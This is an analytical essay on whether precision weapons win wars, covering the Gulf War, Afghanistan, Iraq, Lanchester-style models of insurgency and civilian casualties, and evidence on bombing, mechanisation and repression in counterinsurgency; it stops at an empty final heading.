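Hallion's numbers would give a 67 to 77 per cent chance of a hit, not 90. His miss distance for the Second World War also looks too large, since Air Force Magazine (2010) gives 1,200 feet for 1943 and about 1,000 by the end of the war. Better aiming computers had improved unguided bombing too. By 1991, according to Bloomgarden and Conetta, a target of this size took 30 unguided bombs or one laser-guided bomb. Guided bombs therefore still greatly reduced the number of aircraft and crews needed, but only if the crews already knew where the target was.

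### The Gulf War

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, launched its ground offensive on 24 February, and ceased fire 100 hours later. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times as high. The most accurate published forecast had overestimated the coalition's casualties by a factor of three. Estimates of the Iraqi military dead range from a few thousand to about 100,000.

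Most of the bombs dropped in Desert Storm were unguided, though television viewers saw guided ones fly through doors and ventilation shafts. *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that guided weapons made up 8 per cent of the tonnage and 84 per cent of the cost of munitions. Manufacturers had advertised one bomb per target, but the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. A longer version, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), found that the F-117 stealth aircraft hit its targets 41 to 60 per cent of the time, not the 80 per cent the air force had reported.

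Air-power advocates thought this audit badly misleading. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* objected that the audit made guided weapons look no better than older, cheaper ones. The objection has some force, because tonnage per target is a poor measure of accuracy. GAO acknowledged that commanders often bombed a target again because they could not tell whether they had already destroyed it. CNA, an American military research institute, calculated that laser-guided bombs hit bridges 60 per cent of the time and unguided bombs less than one time in 14.

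The advocates' main argument is that the bombing made the ground army's task easier. Hallion describes how guided weapons opened gaps in Iraq's air defences on the first night, destroyed aircraft inside their shelters and cut bridges, so that Iraqi columns bunched up and many soldiers abandoned their vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the air campaign with destroying 39 per cent of Iraq's tanks before the ground battle, while Biddle puts the figure at 48 per cent. Most of the conscripts on the border then surrendered with little resistance.

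Biddle accepts that the bombing did great damage but doubts that it explains the coalition's low losses. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than a quarter of its tanks. At least 600 of the surviving tanks belonged to units that fought back, more tanks than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

### The battle of 73 Easting

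On the afternoon of 26 February, the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment drove through a sandstorm into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. The leading troop had nine M1 tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the whole battle, while their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

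These Iraqis had not given up. They fired at the Americans from close range and counterattacked after dark. Better tanks are not a sufficient explanation either. US Marines elsewhere in the theatre lost fewer tanks than the army did, although most Marine tanks dated from the 1960s and had no thermal sights. At the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a skilled mock enemy with simulated Soviet-designed tanks almost always beat visiting units equipped with the M1.

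Biddle points instead to basic Iraqi mistakes. The Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles could not stop a shell, and they gave away the tanks' positions on an otherwise flat plain. Forward observers sent no warning of the attack. Many crews had apparently left their vehicles because aircraft were targeting them, and mistook the first shots for another air raid.

The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation that tracked each vehicle. Researchers could use it to rerun the battle with two of the Iraqi mistakes corrected or some American advantages removed.

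| Iraqi mistakes | American force | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions and no warning | As in 1991 | 2 |
| No warning only | As in 1991 | 5 |
| Exposed positions only | As in 1991 | About 2 |
| Neither | As in 1991 | Almost 50 |
| Exposed positions only | Without thermal sights | 39 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Without thermal sights | 16 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Without thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
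| Exposed positions and no warning | Strung out on the march | More than 25 |

In the simulation, the long range of the Americans' thermal sights no longer mattered when the Iraqis dug in properly, because they stayed below ground until the Americans came close. These results fit Biddle's wider theory that better weapons are mainly effective against unskilled armies.

The same results support a more optimistic view of the technology. The fully equipped American force won almost as easily when the Iraqis made one mistake as when they made two, so only a nearly faultless defence would have helped them. Few armies can defend that well, and Biddle agrees that the United States could expect similar victories over opponents as unskilled as Iraq. The simulation covers only one battle in open desert, and its results depend on how the programmers modelled sights, crews and sand.

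Against Iraq's army, the coalition met all four conditions for a decisive weapon. The gap in capability was large, it lasted the six weeks the war required, and Iraq did not adapt in time. The political aim was also modest. Kuwait's government returned from exile to a population that mostly wanted it back, so the coalition did not have to rule anyone for long. Saddam Hussein remained in power, and The National Interest's *America's Success in the Gulf War Forever Changed the World* describes this as a problem for Washington for another twelve years. But the coalition had 795,000 troops, so the war could not show whether a small ground force would have been enough.

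### Network-centric warfare and "transformation"

During the 1990s many American planners concluded that precision weapons would make small ground forces enough. Malkasian notes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the bombing campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that air power could achieve most American goals, even though local ground forces had fought in both places.

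In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski proposed network-centric warfare, a theory of how information could replace numbers. Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare* says he took the idea from the retailer Wal-Mart, which shared sales data with its suppliers in real time so that they could adjust production and deliveries. An armed force would similarly link its sensors, commanders and weapons. A scout who saw a tank could pass its position to whichever aircraft or gun was best placed to hit it. Units that knew where everyone was could spread out, act faster than the enemy and keep fewer troops in reserve against surprises.

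Donald Rumsfeld, who became defense secretary in 2001, made this the core of a programme he called "transformation". He wanted lighter forces that could deploy quickly and rely more on knowledge, speed and precision than on numbers. He put Cebrowski in charge of a new Pentagon office to promote the change.

In Afghanistan and Iraq, the network often collected more information than people could use. Hudson Institute describes headquarters in Kuwait and Qatar that received masses of duplicate, ambiguous and contradictory reports, which the computers of the time could not sort. Faster processing can reduce that problem, but a network can share only what its sensors detect. Those sensors were much better at recognising a tank than at identifying a rebel in a crowded street.

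### The Afghan model

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States set out to destroy al-Qaeda and overthrow the Taliban government that sheltered it. It had no army near Afghanistan, so it sent small teams of special forces to join the Northern Alliance, a group of militias that had been losing a civil war. The Alliance had 15,000 fighters and the Taliban had 45,000, according to HistoryNet. The teams found Taliban positions and either marked them with lasers or sent their coordinates to aircraft overhead. After the aircraft bombed the positions, the militias advanced.

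The bombing began on 7 October. The northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 10 November and Kabul three days later, and about 5,000 Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters surrendered at Kunduz on 26 November, according to *Afghanistan and Future Warfare*. In early December the Taliban abandoned Kandahar, their last major city.

Andres, Wills and Griffith (2005), in *Winning With Allies*, argue that about 50 special forces personnel did what planners had expected to take 50,000 American ground troops. They think the method would work in many other places and has a political advantage, because local allies end up governing the country instead of a foreign army.

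In *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, Biddle (2002) drew on 46 interviews with participants and an inspection of the terrain, and found much more close combat than popular accounts described. At the hamlet of Bai Beche, defenders survived the bombing in old Soviet-built positions, and the Northern Alliance had to overrun them. In two other battles, al-Qaeda fighters crept to point-blank range before anyone saw them. American infantry faced the same problem in Operation Anaconda in March 2002. Biddle compares the air strikes to the artillery barrages of 1916, which killed many of the men in the trenches but left enough alive to stop a poorly executed attack.

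The disagreement is mainly about how good the local allies must be. *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare* (Biddle 2005) argues that the model is extremely lethal when the allies are about as skilled and motivated as their enemies, but fails when they are not. Andres and colleagues think air power can make up for more of the difference. The 2003 campaign in northern Iraq gives their view some support. Kurdish fighters with a record of losing conventional battles pushed back Iraqi army divisions with the help of a few special forces teams and many aircraft. But those divisions were also watching their government collapse, and the main northern cities, Kirkuk and Mosul, fell only after Baghdad had.

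Another drawback of relying on allies was that they did not always share American priorities. In December 2001 the United States left most of the ground fighting at Tora Bora, in the mountains near Pakistan, to Afghan militias that had little interest in risking their lives to catch Osama bin Laden. He escaped, and American forces did not find him for almost ten years.

### Iraq: three weeks and eight years

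Rumsfeld pressed his generals to invade Iraq with far fewer troops than the roughly 400,000 in earlier plans. About 130,000 American and 45,000 British troops took part, with smaller contingents from Australia and Poland. The invading force was less than a quarter the size of the 1991 coalition, although the aim was now to take over a country of some 25 million people. About two-thirds of the bombs and missiles that aircraft used were guided.

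The smaller force was enough to defeat Iraq's army. Ground troops crossed the border on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. When President George W. Bush declared an end to major combat on 1 May, 139 American service members had died.

General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, had told a Senate committee in February that occupying Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called such estimates "wildly off the mark" and said it was hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war. But guided weapons had reduced only the number of troops needed to defeat an army. A common planning rule of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants implied about 500,000 for Iraq, counting reliable Iraqi forces.

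Looters stripped ministries while American soldiers stood by, and other looters emptied unguarded ammunition depots. Insurgents later made roadside bombs from the shells. In May the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving several hundred thousand trained men without a salary. A larger force might have protected the depots, but it could not have reversed that decision, so the shortage of troops was only one cause of the insurgency.

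The insurgents stopped fighting in the open, as outmatched forces usually do. When they held a city, the United States had to send infantry. It took more than 10,000 American and Iraqi troops to clear Fallujah house by house in November 2004. Washington kept hoping to leave the fighting to new Iraqi forces, so the number of American troops fluctuated between roughly 115,000 and 160,000 until the end of 2006. By then Sunni and Shia militias were killing thousands of civilians a month.

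In January 2007 Bush announced a "surge" of five extra brigades. American troop numbers reached about 170,000 that autumn, and General David Petraeus moved many of them from large bases into small posts in Baghdad's neighbourhoods. American deaths fell from 904 in 2007 to 314 in 2008. Civilian deaths fell from about 29,000 in 2006 to about 10,000 in 2008, according to the research group Iraq Body Count.

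The timing alone does not show that the extra troops were responsible. In Anbar province, Sunni tribes had begun to turn against al-Qaeda in 2006, before the surge, and the United States later paid about 100,000 fighters in similar groups to guard their own areas. The Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to stop fighting in August 2007. Some researchers think the killing declined because militias had already driven their victims out. A group led by the geographer John Agnew found that night-time lights in several of Baghdad's Sunni districts had dimmed before the surge could have had much effect.

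Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared these explanations in a 2012 article, using military records of violence and interviews with 70 officers. In 24 of 38 areas, violence fell faster after local Sunni fighters changed sides. But earlier tribal revolts against al-Qaeda had failed because nobody protected the tribes from revenge. Biddle and his colleagues concluded that the surge and the tribal revolt each needed the other. They doubted that the violence would have ended by itself, because militias that had emptied one district tended to use it as a base for attacking the next. Their explanation is the most convincing, although the data cannot show what would have happened without the extra brigades.

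Precision weapons met the first two conditions in Iraq, since nobody matched American aircraft at any point in the war. The third held for three weeks, until both Saddam's opponents and his supporters found ways to fight without an army. The fourth was not met for years. The gains of 2007 required more soldiers on the ground and did not last. The last American troops left in December 2011, and in June 2014 Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul from a much larger Iraqi force.

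### The fall of Kabul

The Taliban leadership regrouped in Pakistan after 2001, and by 2006 its fighters were again contesting much of southern Afghanistan. The method that had supposedly saved the United States from sending 50,000 soldiers had led to a war in which American troop numbers reached about 100,000 by 2011.

From 2015 the plan again resembled the Afghan model, with Afghan soldiers doing most of the fighting and American aircraft supporting them. Mason (2015), in *The Strategic Lessons Unlearned from Vietnam, Iraq, and Afghanistan*, predicted in his subtitle that the Afghan forces "will not hold", but air power helped them keep the cities for several years. American aircraft dropped more than 70,000 bombs on the country between the start of the war and 2020, according to an updated article by Conetta (2017).

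In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw, and it sharply reduced its air strikes. In 2021 it pulled out the contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. The government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but commanders had invented many of the names to collect the pay. Many real units surrendered after local negotiations, with little fighting.

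The loss of air support better explains why the Afghan army lost ground than why so much of it would not fight for the government at all. Those who blame the withdrawal point out that the army had been trained to depend on air support and then lost it, as South Vietnam's had in 1975. But the Taliban had no air force and fought mostly with rifles, rockets and captured vehicles, against an army that was better equipped and, officially, several times larger.

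The outcome also counts against the claim by Andres and colleagues that governing through local allies makes a stable peace more likely. In their defence, the United States did not follow that model for long. It built a centralised state and a national army that could not run without foreign money and mechanics, instead of leaving the militias of 2001 to settle matters among themselves. But those militias had fought one another for control of Kabul in the 1990s, so a settlement among them might not have lasted either.

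As the city fell, the United States sent soldiers back to evacuate its citizens and some of the Afghans who had worked with it. At the peak, it needed about 5,800 troops to hold the airport.

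## Why do guerrillas survive against better-armed enemies?

The Taliban survived twenty years of war against armies that could destroy almost anything they could identify. One military explanation is that better weapons do not help soldiers work out whom to shoot. A political explanation is that guerrillas often have more at stake than their opponents and can win by holding out until the other side gives up.

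### The identification problem

The identification problem is the difficulty of telling insurgents from the civilians they live among. Unlike a tank, an insurgent who has hidden his rifle cannot be recognised by sight. He is an insurgent because of what he has done and whom he obeys, and often only his neighbours know that.

Villagers who could identify guerrillas often have good reason to keep quiet. In his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that people mostly inform for the side that controls their village, because that side can protect them from revenge. A government therefore gets the least information in the villages the rebels control, where it needs it most. It can station soldiers there until people feel safe enough to talk, or it can act on guesses. Guessing harms many innocent people, and once soldiers are as likely to shell loyal villagers as disloyal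 ones, the loyal ones might as well join the rebels for protection.

Governments have long tried to tell guerrillas from civilians by issuing identity papers. In Malaya, where communist guerrillas fought British rule from 1948, the authorities registered nearly everyone over twelve and issued identity cards with photographs and thumbprints. The guerrillas responded by seizing and destroying cards.

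### Lanchester's square law

Simple mathematical models show how much identification matters. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known model of open battle in 1916. Let R be the number of government soldiers and G the number of guerrillas. Each guerrilla puts g soldiers out of action per day, and each soldier puts r guerrillas out of action per day. In open battle everyone can see the enemy, so each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

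R′ = −gG

G′ = −rR

R′ and G′ are the rates at which R and G change. The quantity rR² − gG² changes at the rate 2rR·R′ − 2gG·G′, which equals −2rgRG + 2rgRG, or zero. The quantity therefore stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, the guerrillas run out first, so the government wins when rR² > gG².

Under the square law, a force's strength in open battle is the effectiveness of its weapons times the square of its numbers, because a larger force both shoots more and takes longer to wear down. If the two sides are equally effective, 2,000 soldiers who meet 1,000 guerrillas in the open will kill them all and lose about 270 of their own. A force with half the enemy's numbers needs weapons four times as effective to draw. Guerrillas usually have fewer people and worse weapons, so they have good reason to avoid open battle.

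### Shooting at a hidden enemy

In 1962 the American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman adapted Lanchester's combat model to ambushes in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. The guerrillas can aim at the soldiers, but the soldiers can only fire into the area where the guerrillas are hiding. As guerrillas die, more of that fire hits nothing. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, calculates that the government force needs about 1.4 times as many soldiers as there are guerrillas if both sides are equally effective, or weapons twice as good if their numbers are equal. The guerrillas' advantage is fairly small because the soldiers still know roughly where they are.

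Hiding among civilians is much more effective. A more general version of the model keeps R′ = −gG but changes the second equation to

G′ = −rR·p(G)

where p(G) is the chance that a government shot is aimed at an insurgent. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, show that the constant quantity is now (r/2)R² − g∫(u/p(u))du, with the integral running from 0 to G. To win, the government therefore needs more than √((2g/r)∫(u/p(u))du) soldiers. If every shot is aimed at an insurgent, p is always 1 and the formula reduces to the square law.

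A simple choice for p is m + (1 − m)G/P, where P is the whole population, insurgents included. The soldiers aim a share m of their fire at people they have correctly identified as insurgents. The rest hits people at random, so a fraction G/P of it hits insurgents. Suppose that 1,000 insurgents live in a population of 100,000 and that both sides are equally effective. The second column of the table below gives the number of soldiers the government needs.

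The third column uses a formula from *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars* (Kress and MacKay, 2025) for the number of civilians who die before the last insurgent does. When insurgents are a small part of the population and m is not too low, the formula gives roughly (1 − m)/m civilian deaths per insurgent.

| Share of fire aimed at identified insurgents (m) | Soldiers needed | Civilians killed |
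|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 1,410 | 990 |
| 10% | 3,070 | 8,600 |
| 1% | 7,850 | 62,400 |
| 0% | 14,100 | 99,000 (everyone) |

The numbers of soldiers in the last two rows of the second column are somewhat too high, because they don't account for insurgents becoming more likely to be hit by chance as the civilians around them die.

An army that aims a tenth of its fire needs less than a quarter as many soldiers as one that aims none. To get the same reduction through firepower alone, it would need weapons about 21 times as effective, because the number of soldiers required is inversely proportional to the square root of r. Deadlier weapons also don't improve the third column, because they kill insurgents and civilians faster but in the same proportion.

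Information is not always the better investment. Kress points out that a given percentage improvement in weapons helps an army more than the same percentage improvement in information. In the table, raising m tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent, saves only as many soldiers as making weapons about 6.5 times as effective. But an army that starts with almost no information can often improve it tenfold, while few can make every soldier several times as lethal.

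Kress and MacKay apply their formula to the war in Gaza, which had about 2.1 million people and 30,000 to 40,000 Hamas militants when the war began in 2023. Based on reported deaths up to December 2024, they assume that Israel aimed about a third of its fire accurately at militants, which implies two civilian deaths for every militant killed. They call these estimates highly uncertain because the figure for militant deaths comes from Israel and Hamas denies it. If one third is right, aiming another 1 per cent of the fire at militants would have reduced total civilian deaths by about 4.5 per cent.

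Guerrillas can also make a government choose which places to defend. Slavík and Švígler show that a government with too few soldiers to win everywhere kills the most guerrillas by sending enough troops to win in some places and none to others, with at most one exception. In the places without troops, nobody can protect people who identify the insurgents.

### When civilian deaths produce recruits

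In the model so far, civilian deaths do not affect the fighting. *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (Kress and Szechtman 2009) adds the possibility that they bring the insurgents new recruits, θ for each civilian killed. When only a few insurgents are left, almost all unaimed fire hits civilians. Out of every 100 people the army kills, about 100m are then insurgents and 100(1 − m) are civilians, whose deaths produce 100θ(1 − m) recruits. The insurgency grows back if the recruits outnumber the dead insurgents, which happens when m is less than θ/(1 + θ).

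If every two civilian deaths produce one recruit, for instance, θ is 0.5 and the army must aim more than a third of its fire correctly to win. An army that manages only 10 per cent cannot win however many soldiers it has. In the example above, the 1,000 insurgents would grow towards about 26,000, more than a quarter of the population. Neither r nor R affects that limit, so with a larger army or better weapons the insurgency would only approach it sooner. The government can at best contain the insurgency, and only if it can keep replacing its own losses. If the army's accuracy is above the threshold, the government can win unless the insurgency has already grown too large.

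The weakest assumption is that recruitment rises in proportion to civilian deaths. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) suggests that a few deaths may prompt almost nobody to join, and that recruitment may level off once few potential fighters remain. It may fall if the survivors turn against the rebels or the army cuts the rebels off from the population. If recruitment follows these patterns, small differences in the starting numbers can decide who wins, and extra firepower can sometimes make the government lose.

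### Popular support and the size of each side

*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models a revolt as a contest for populated territory. Some areas support the government and others the rebels, and either side can capture both kinds. Both sides depend on the population for recruits and information, and find it easier to take a friendly area than a hostile one.

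The government wins if the ratio of its supporters to the rest of the population is greater than the rate at which rebels retake areas friendly to them divided by the rate at which the government can capture those areas. If 60 per cent of people support the government, the first ratio is 1.5, so the government wins unless the rebels are at least 1.5 times as effective in those areas as it is. The rebels win if the same condition holds with the sides reversed, and if neither side meets its condition, the war ends in a stalemate. The number of fighters each side starts with does not affect the result, as long as both begin with some presence in friendly territory.

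A side that fights well where people support it can therefore avoid defeat, but to win it must also fight well where people oppose it. This assumes that people's loyalties stay fixed. When Atkinson and colleagues let people in the model drift towards whichever side controls more of the country, stalemates become unstable, one side eventually takes everything, and the outcome again depends on the starting position. Afghanistan in August 2021 looked more like this second version of the model, as unit after unit surrendered to the side it expected to win.

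The article's forecasts from June 2011 had mixed success. In Libya, Atkinson and colleagues expected a long stalemate unless NATO's intervention also weakened Gaddafi in the areas loyal to him. The rebels entered Tripoli two months later. In Syria, they reasoned that a government with the support of only about 10 per cent of the population would need to be nine times as effective as the rebels in its own areas. The government lasted until December 2024, with extensive help from Russia and Iran. Neither case refutes the model, because nobody can measure the effectiveness ratios independently and foreign help can change them. But for the same reasons, it is hard to say what outcome would refute it.

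### What the models leave out

Lanchester's equations describe a continuous exchange of fire that ends when one side is wiped out, but guerrillas decide when to fight and can rest for years across a border, as the Taliban did in Pakistan. Most governments stop fighting long before they run out of soldiers. The models also treat m as a fixed number, although it depends on whether people trust the army enough to talk to it.

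Kress describes a version in which the government can never wipe out the insurgents, because its information gets worse as they become fewer and harder to find. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since some governments have destroyed insurgencies completely, as Sri Lanka did to the Tamil Tigers in 2009. The Tigers, however, held territory and fought much of that last campaign as a conventional army.

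In *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency*, Kott and Skarin (2016) observe that most evidence for theories of insurgency is anecdotal, and that few people would trust a model to predict how an insurgency will develop. Their example is the debate over the 2007 surge in Iraq. Advisers on both sides probably agreed that more American troops would protect some Iraqis, anger others and perhaps make the Iraqi government complacent. They disagreed about the size of each effect, and a model cannot settle that until someone measures the effects.

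### Did vehicles make armies worse at finding insurgents?

*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won about 80 per cent of those before the First World War, but only about 40 per cent of the later ones. Lyall and Wilson mainly blame mechanisation, meaning the replacement of marching soldiers with vehicles. A nineteenth-century army on foot got much of its food from the people around it, so its soldiers had to learn who lived where and whom to ask. A mechanised army brings its own fuel and food, sleeps in large bases and drives through villages without stopping, so its soldiers learn less about the people who live there.

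In Lyall and Wilson's statistical tests, armies with more vehicles per soldier won less often. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne Division, which had few armoured vehicles and often patrolled on foot, gathered better information and faced less violence than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division.

If this explanation is right, a technology that helped armies win conventional battles made them worse at irregular war. But armies acquired vehicles in the same decades that nationalism spread and colonial empires weakened. Kott and Skarin also mention cheap, reliable rifles such as the Kalashnikov and the reluctance of Western governments to use the brutal methods of earlier centuries. These causes are hard to separate in a dataset that covers two hundred years. The comparison within Iraq avoids that problem, but the two divisions were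 responsible for different areas. The 4th Infantry Division had Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where more people had lost power in the invasion.

Soldiers who served in Iraq often had a better opinion of armour. Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint*, argue that a crew behind armour can wait to check whether someone approaching is a threat, whereas a soldier on foot may have to shoot first. They matched records of civilian deaths in each Iraqi district, month by month from 2004 to 2008, with the equipment of the American battalions there. In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, they report that mechanised units caused fewer civilian deaths than dismounted ones and probably spared hundreds of Iraqis, though they call these findings suggestive.

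The two results can both be true, because Lyall and Wilson measured who won, while Van Wie and Walden measured whom soldiers killed by mistake. *Force Mechanization and Violence against Civilians*, which covers conflicts in many countries from 1989 to 2016, supports this reading. Governments with more mechanised armies did not kill more civilians, but the rebels fighting them did, possibly because mechanised armies fight well but learn less from the population, which leaves civilians more exposed to the rebels. An army could therefore use armour to protect its soldiers and still need people on foot to identify the insurgents.

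### Bombing villages in South Vietnam

The Vietnam War is a more direct test of what happens when an army attacks insurgents without knowing exactly where they are. Throughout the war, American aircraft bombed targets in and around South Vietnamese villages to weaken the Viet Cong and help the South's government regain control. This bombing was separate from the campaigns meant to coerce the North. The American military rated the security of more than 10,000 hamlets every month, so researchers have unusually detailed records.

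Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas used these ratings in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). Pilots were more likely to bomb hamlets where the Viet Cong were already strong, so a simple comparison would make bombing look harmful even if it had no effect. The study therefore compared bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had started under similar control and resembled them in other ways. Control shifted towards the Viet Cong in the bombed hamlets. Several statistical methods gave the same result, but all assume that the comparison accounts for whatever led pilots to bomb one hamlet and not another.

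Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin largely avoided that assumption in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). From 1969 an American computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score and rounded it to one of five grades. Planners saw only the grade, and a worse grade made bombing more likely. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were practically identical but received different grades. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the original scores and compared hamlets on either side of each rounding point.

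Bombing increased the Viet Cong's military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups. It also lowered a hamlet's later security scores, which made further bombing more likely. Because rounding these scores up or down was close to assigning bombing at random, this is some of the best evidence that badly aimed force can strengthen an insurgency. The evidence applies most directly to hamlets near the rounding points and doesn't show what more precise bombing would have done.

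Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between a US Marine region and an army region. The Marines put more effort into village security and sent small squads to live with local militias, while the army relied more on firepower. Hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer attacks, and people there had a better opinion of the Americans. This comparison is less reliable because it uses only one boundary, and the two sides may have differed in other ways.

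### Unequal stakes

Guerrillas have sometimes won wars after their opponents had largely defeated them militarily. In Algeria, electrified border fences and the resettlement of about two million people helped France break up most of the large rebel units inside the country by 1960, but France still left two years later.

Andrew Mack explained such defeats in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). The insurgents are fighting a total war for their survival or independence, but they cannot invade the larger power, so the war is optional for its citizens. Its government cannot justify full mobilisation, and as the deaths and spending continue, more people ask why they should bear them. The insurgents can win without defeating the opposing army if they avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses until the other side's politicians decide to leave.

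Kott and Skarin describe a model of the Irish War of Independence in which British security measures reduce the number of insurgents through arrests but create resentment that brings in new ones. Insurgent attacks make the British public tired of the war and increase the pressure to withdraw. The Lanchester models leave out this war-weariness, and a side in them keeps fighting until it has nobody left.

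In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft accepted that political weariness matters but argued that Mack had not explained why some strong powers win small wars quickly, before anyone tires of them. He studied about 200 conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power. The weaker side won 12 per cent of those in the first half of the nineteenth century and 55 per cent of those after 1950.

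Arreguín-Toft classified each side's strategy as direct if it attacks or defends against the other's armed forces, and indirect if it aims at the other's will to fight. Guerrilla war is indirect, and so is what he calls barbarism, the deliberate harming of civilians or prisoners. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when both used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time when they used opposite kinds. In his view, a conventional army that chases guerrillas wastes time, and time favours the side with more at stake.

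These percentages do not prove that strategy caused the results. The sides chose their strategies partly because of how they expected the war to go, and a long war in which both changed methods is hard to put into one category. Arreguín-Toft's explanation also depends on Mack's, since a long war does the weaker side little good unless the stronger one can give up without serious harm to itself.

Unlike a foreign army, a government fighting rebels in its own country usually cannot withdraw. Its leaders may lose power, property or their lives if the rebels win, so the two sides' stakes are more equal. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter*, found that irregular civil wars last longer and kill more civilians than other kinds, but governments tend to win them. Rebels do better in conventional civil wars. Guerrilla methods are therefore better at keeping a weak movement alive than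 at putting it in power, unless its main opponent is a foreign army that can go home.

### Can brute force work?

In *Bullets Not Ballots*, Jacqueline Hazelton argues that governments won the counterinsurgency campaigns the West regards as successes, including Malaya, Oman and El Salvador, without major reforms. She rejects the American doctrine of the 2000s, which taught that a government wins by protecting people and governing them better. The governments she studied bought off rival leaders with money or positions, and used force to control civilians and to cut the insurgents off from food and recruits. In Malaya, the British moved about half a million people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages and rationed their food so that they could not feed the guerrillas.

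Moving civilians into camps gets around the problem of telling them apart from guerrillas, because soldiers can treat anyone who remains outside as an enemy. Britain had done this on a larger scale in South Africa between 1900 and 1902. It burned Boer farms and put their inhabitants, black and white, in camps where at least 40,000 people died, most of them children. The Boer guerrillas surrendered in May 1902.

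Hazelton does not recommend these methods. In an extract from her book, published by Army Times as *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), she argues that governments deciding whether to support a counterinsurgency should know what success has involved, and that outside powers have little influence over how local elites fight. Her cases show that reform is not always necessary, but she mostly studied successes, so they cannot show how often brutality fails. Soviet forces in Afghanistan destroyed villages and drove some five million people out of the country, and still lost. Many of the refugees went to Pakistan, where the rebels recruited them.

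The statistical evidence is also divided. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Lyall studied Russian shelling in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Russian gunners often fired without a particular target, and some were drunk, so which villages they hit was partly a matter of chance. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24 per cent compared with similar unshelled villages. The Vietnam studies found the opposite, although Lyall measured short-term attacks, not who controlled the villages.

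A threshold in government violence might explain the difference. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace* discusses Yuri Zhukov's article *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)*, which uses evidence from Chechnya and many other conflicts. Zhukov finds that government violence increases rebellion at low and moderate levels but suppresses it at extreme ones, when joining the rebels becomes more dangerous than staying out. The threshold varies between conflicts, and many governments cannot or will not reach it. Rebels with a foreign refuge and steady supplies, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan, can probably withstand much more violence than isolated ones.

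### Why irregular civil wars became rarer after 1990

Precision weapons probably did not cause the decline in irregular civil wars after the Cold War, because they do not solve the identification problem. A guided bomb hits the place someone chooses but does not help them choose it, so in the model above it raises r without changing m.

Kalyvas and Balcells's explanation, that rebels lost Soviet support and their faith in revolution, fits El Salvador fairly well. The rebels there received American-made rifles captured in Vietnam and sent through Cuba and Nicaragua. They fought the government to a stalemate and signed a peace agreement in January 1992, a few weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. The war had also exhausted both sides, and the United States no longer wanted to finance the Salvadoran army indefinitely.

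If irregular war depends on rebels having money and ideas, new sources of both could make it common again. In a 2018 article, Kalyvas compared jihadist groups to the Marxist rebels of the Cold War, who also had foreign volunteers and a revolutionary ideology that crossed borders.

Modern weapons can still change how rebels fight, especially when they benefit the rebels. Balcells and Kalyvas classify the 2011 Libyan war as conventional, with a clear front line, because foreign support and NATO's air force let lightly armed rebels face the government's army in the open.

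## Do surveillance and precise strikes defeat insurgents and terrorist groups?

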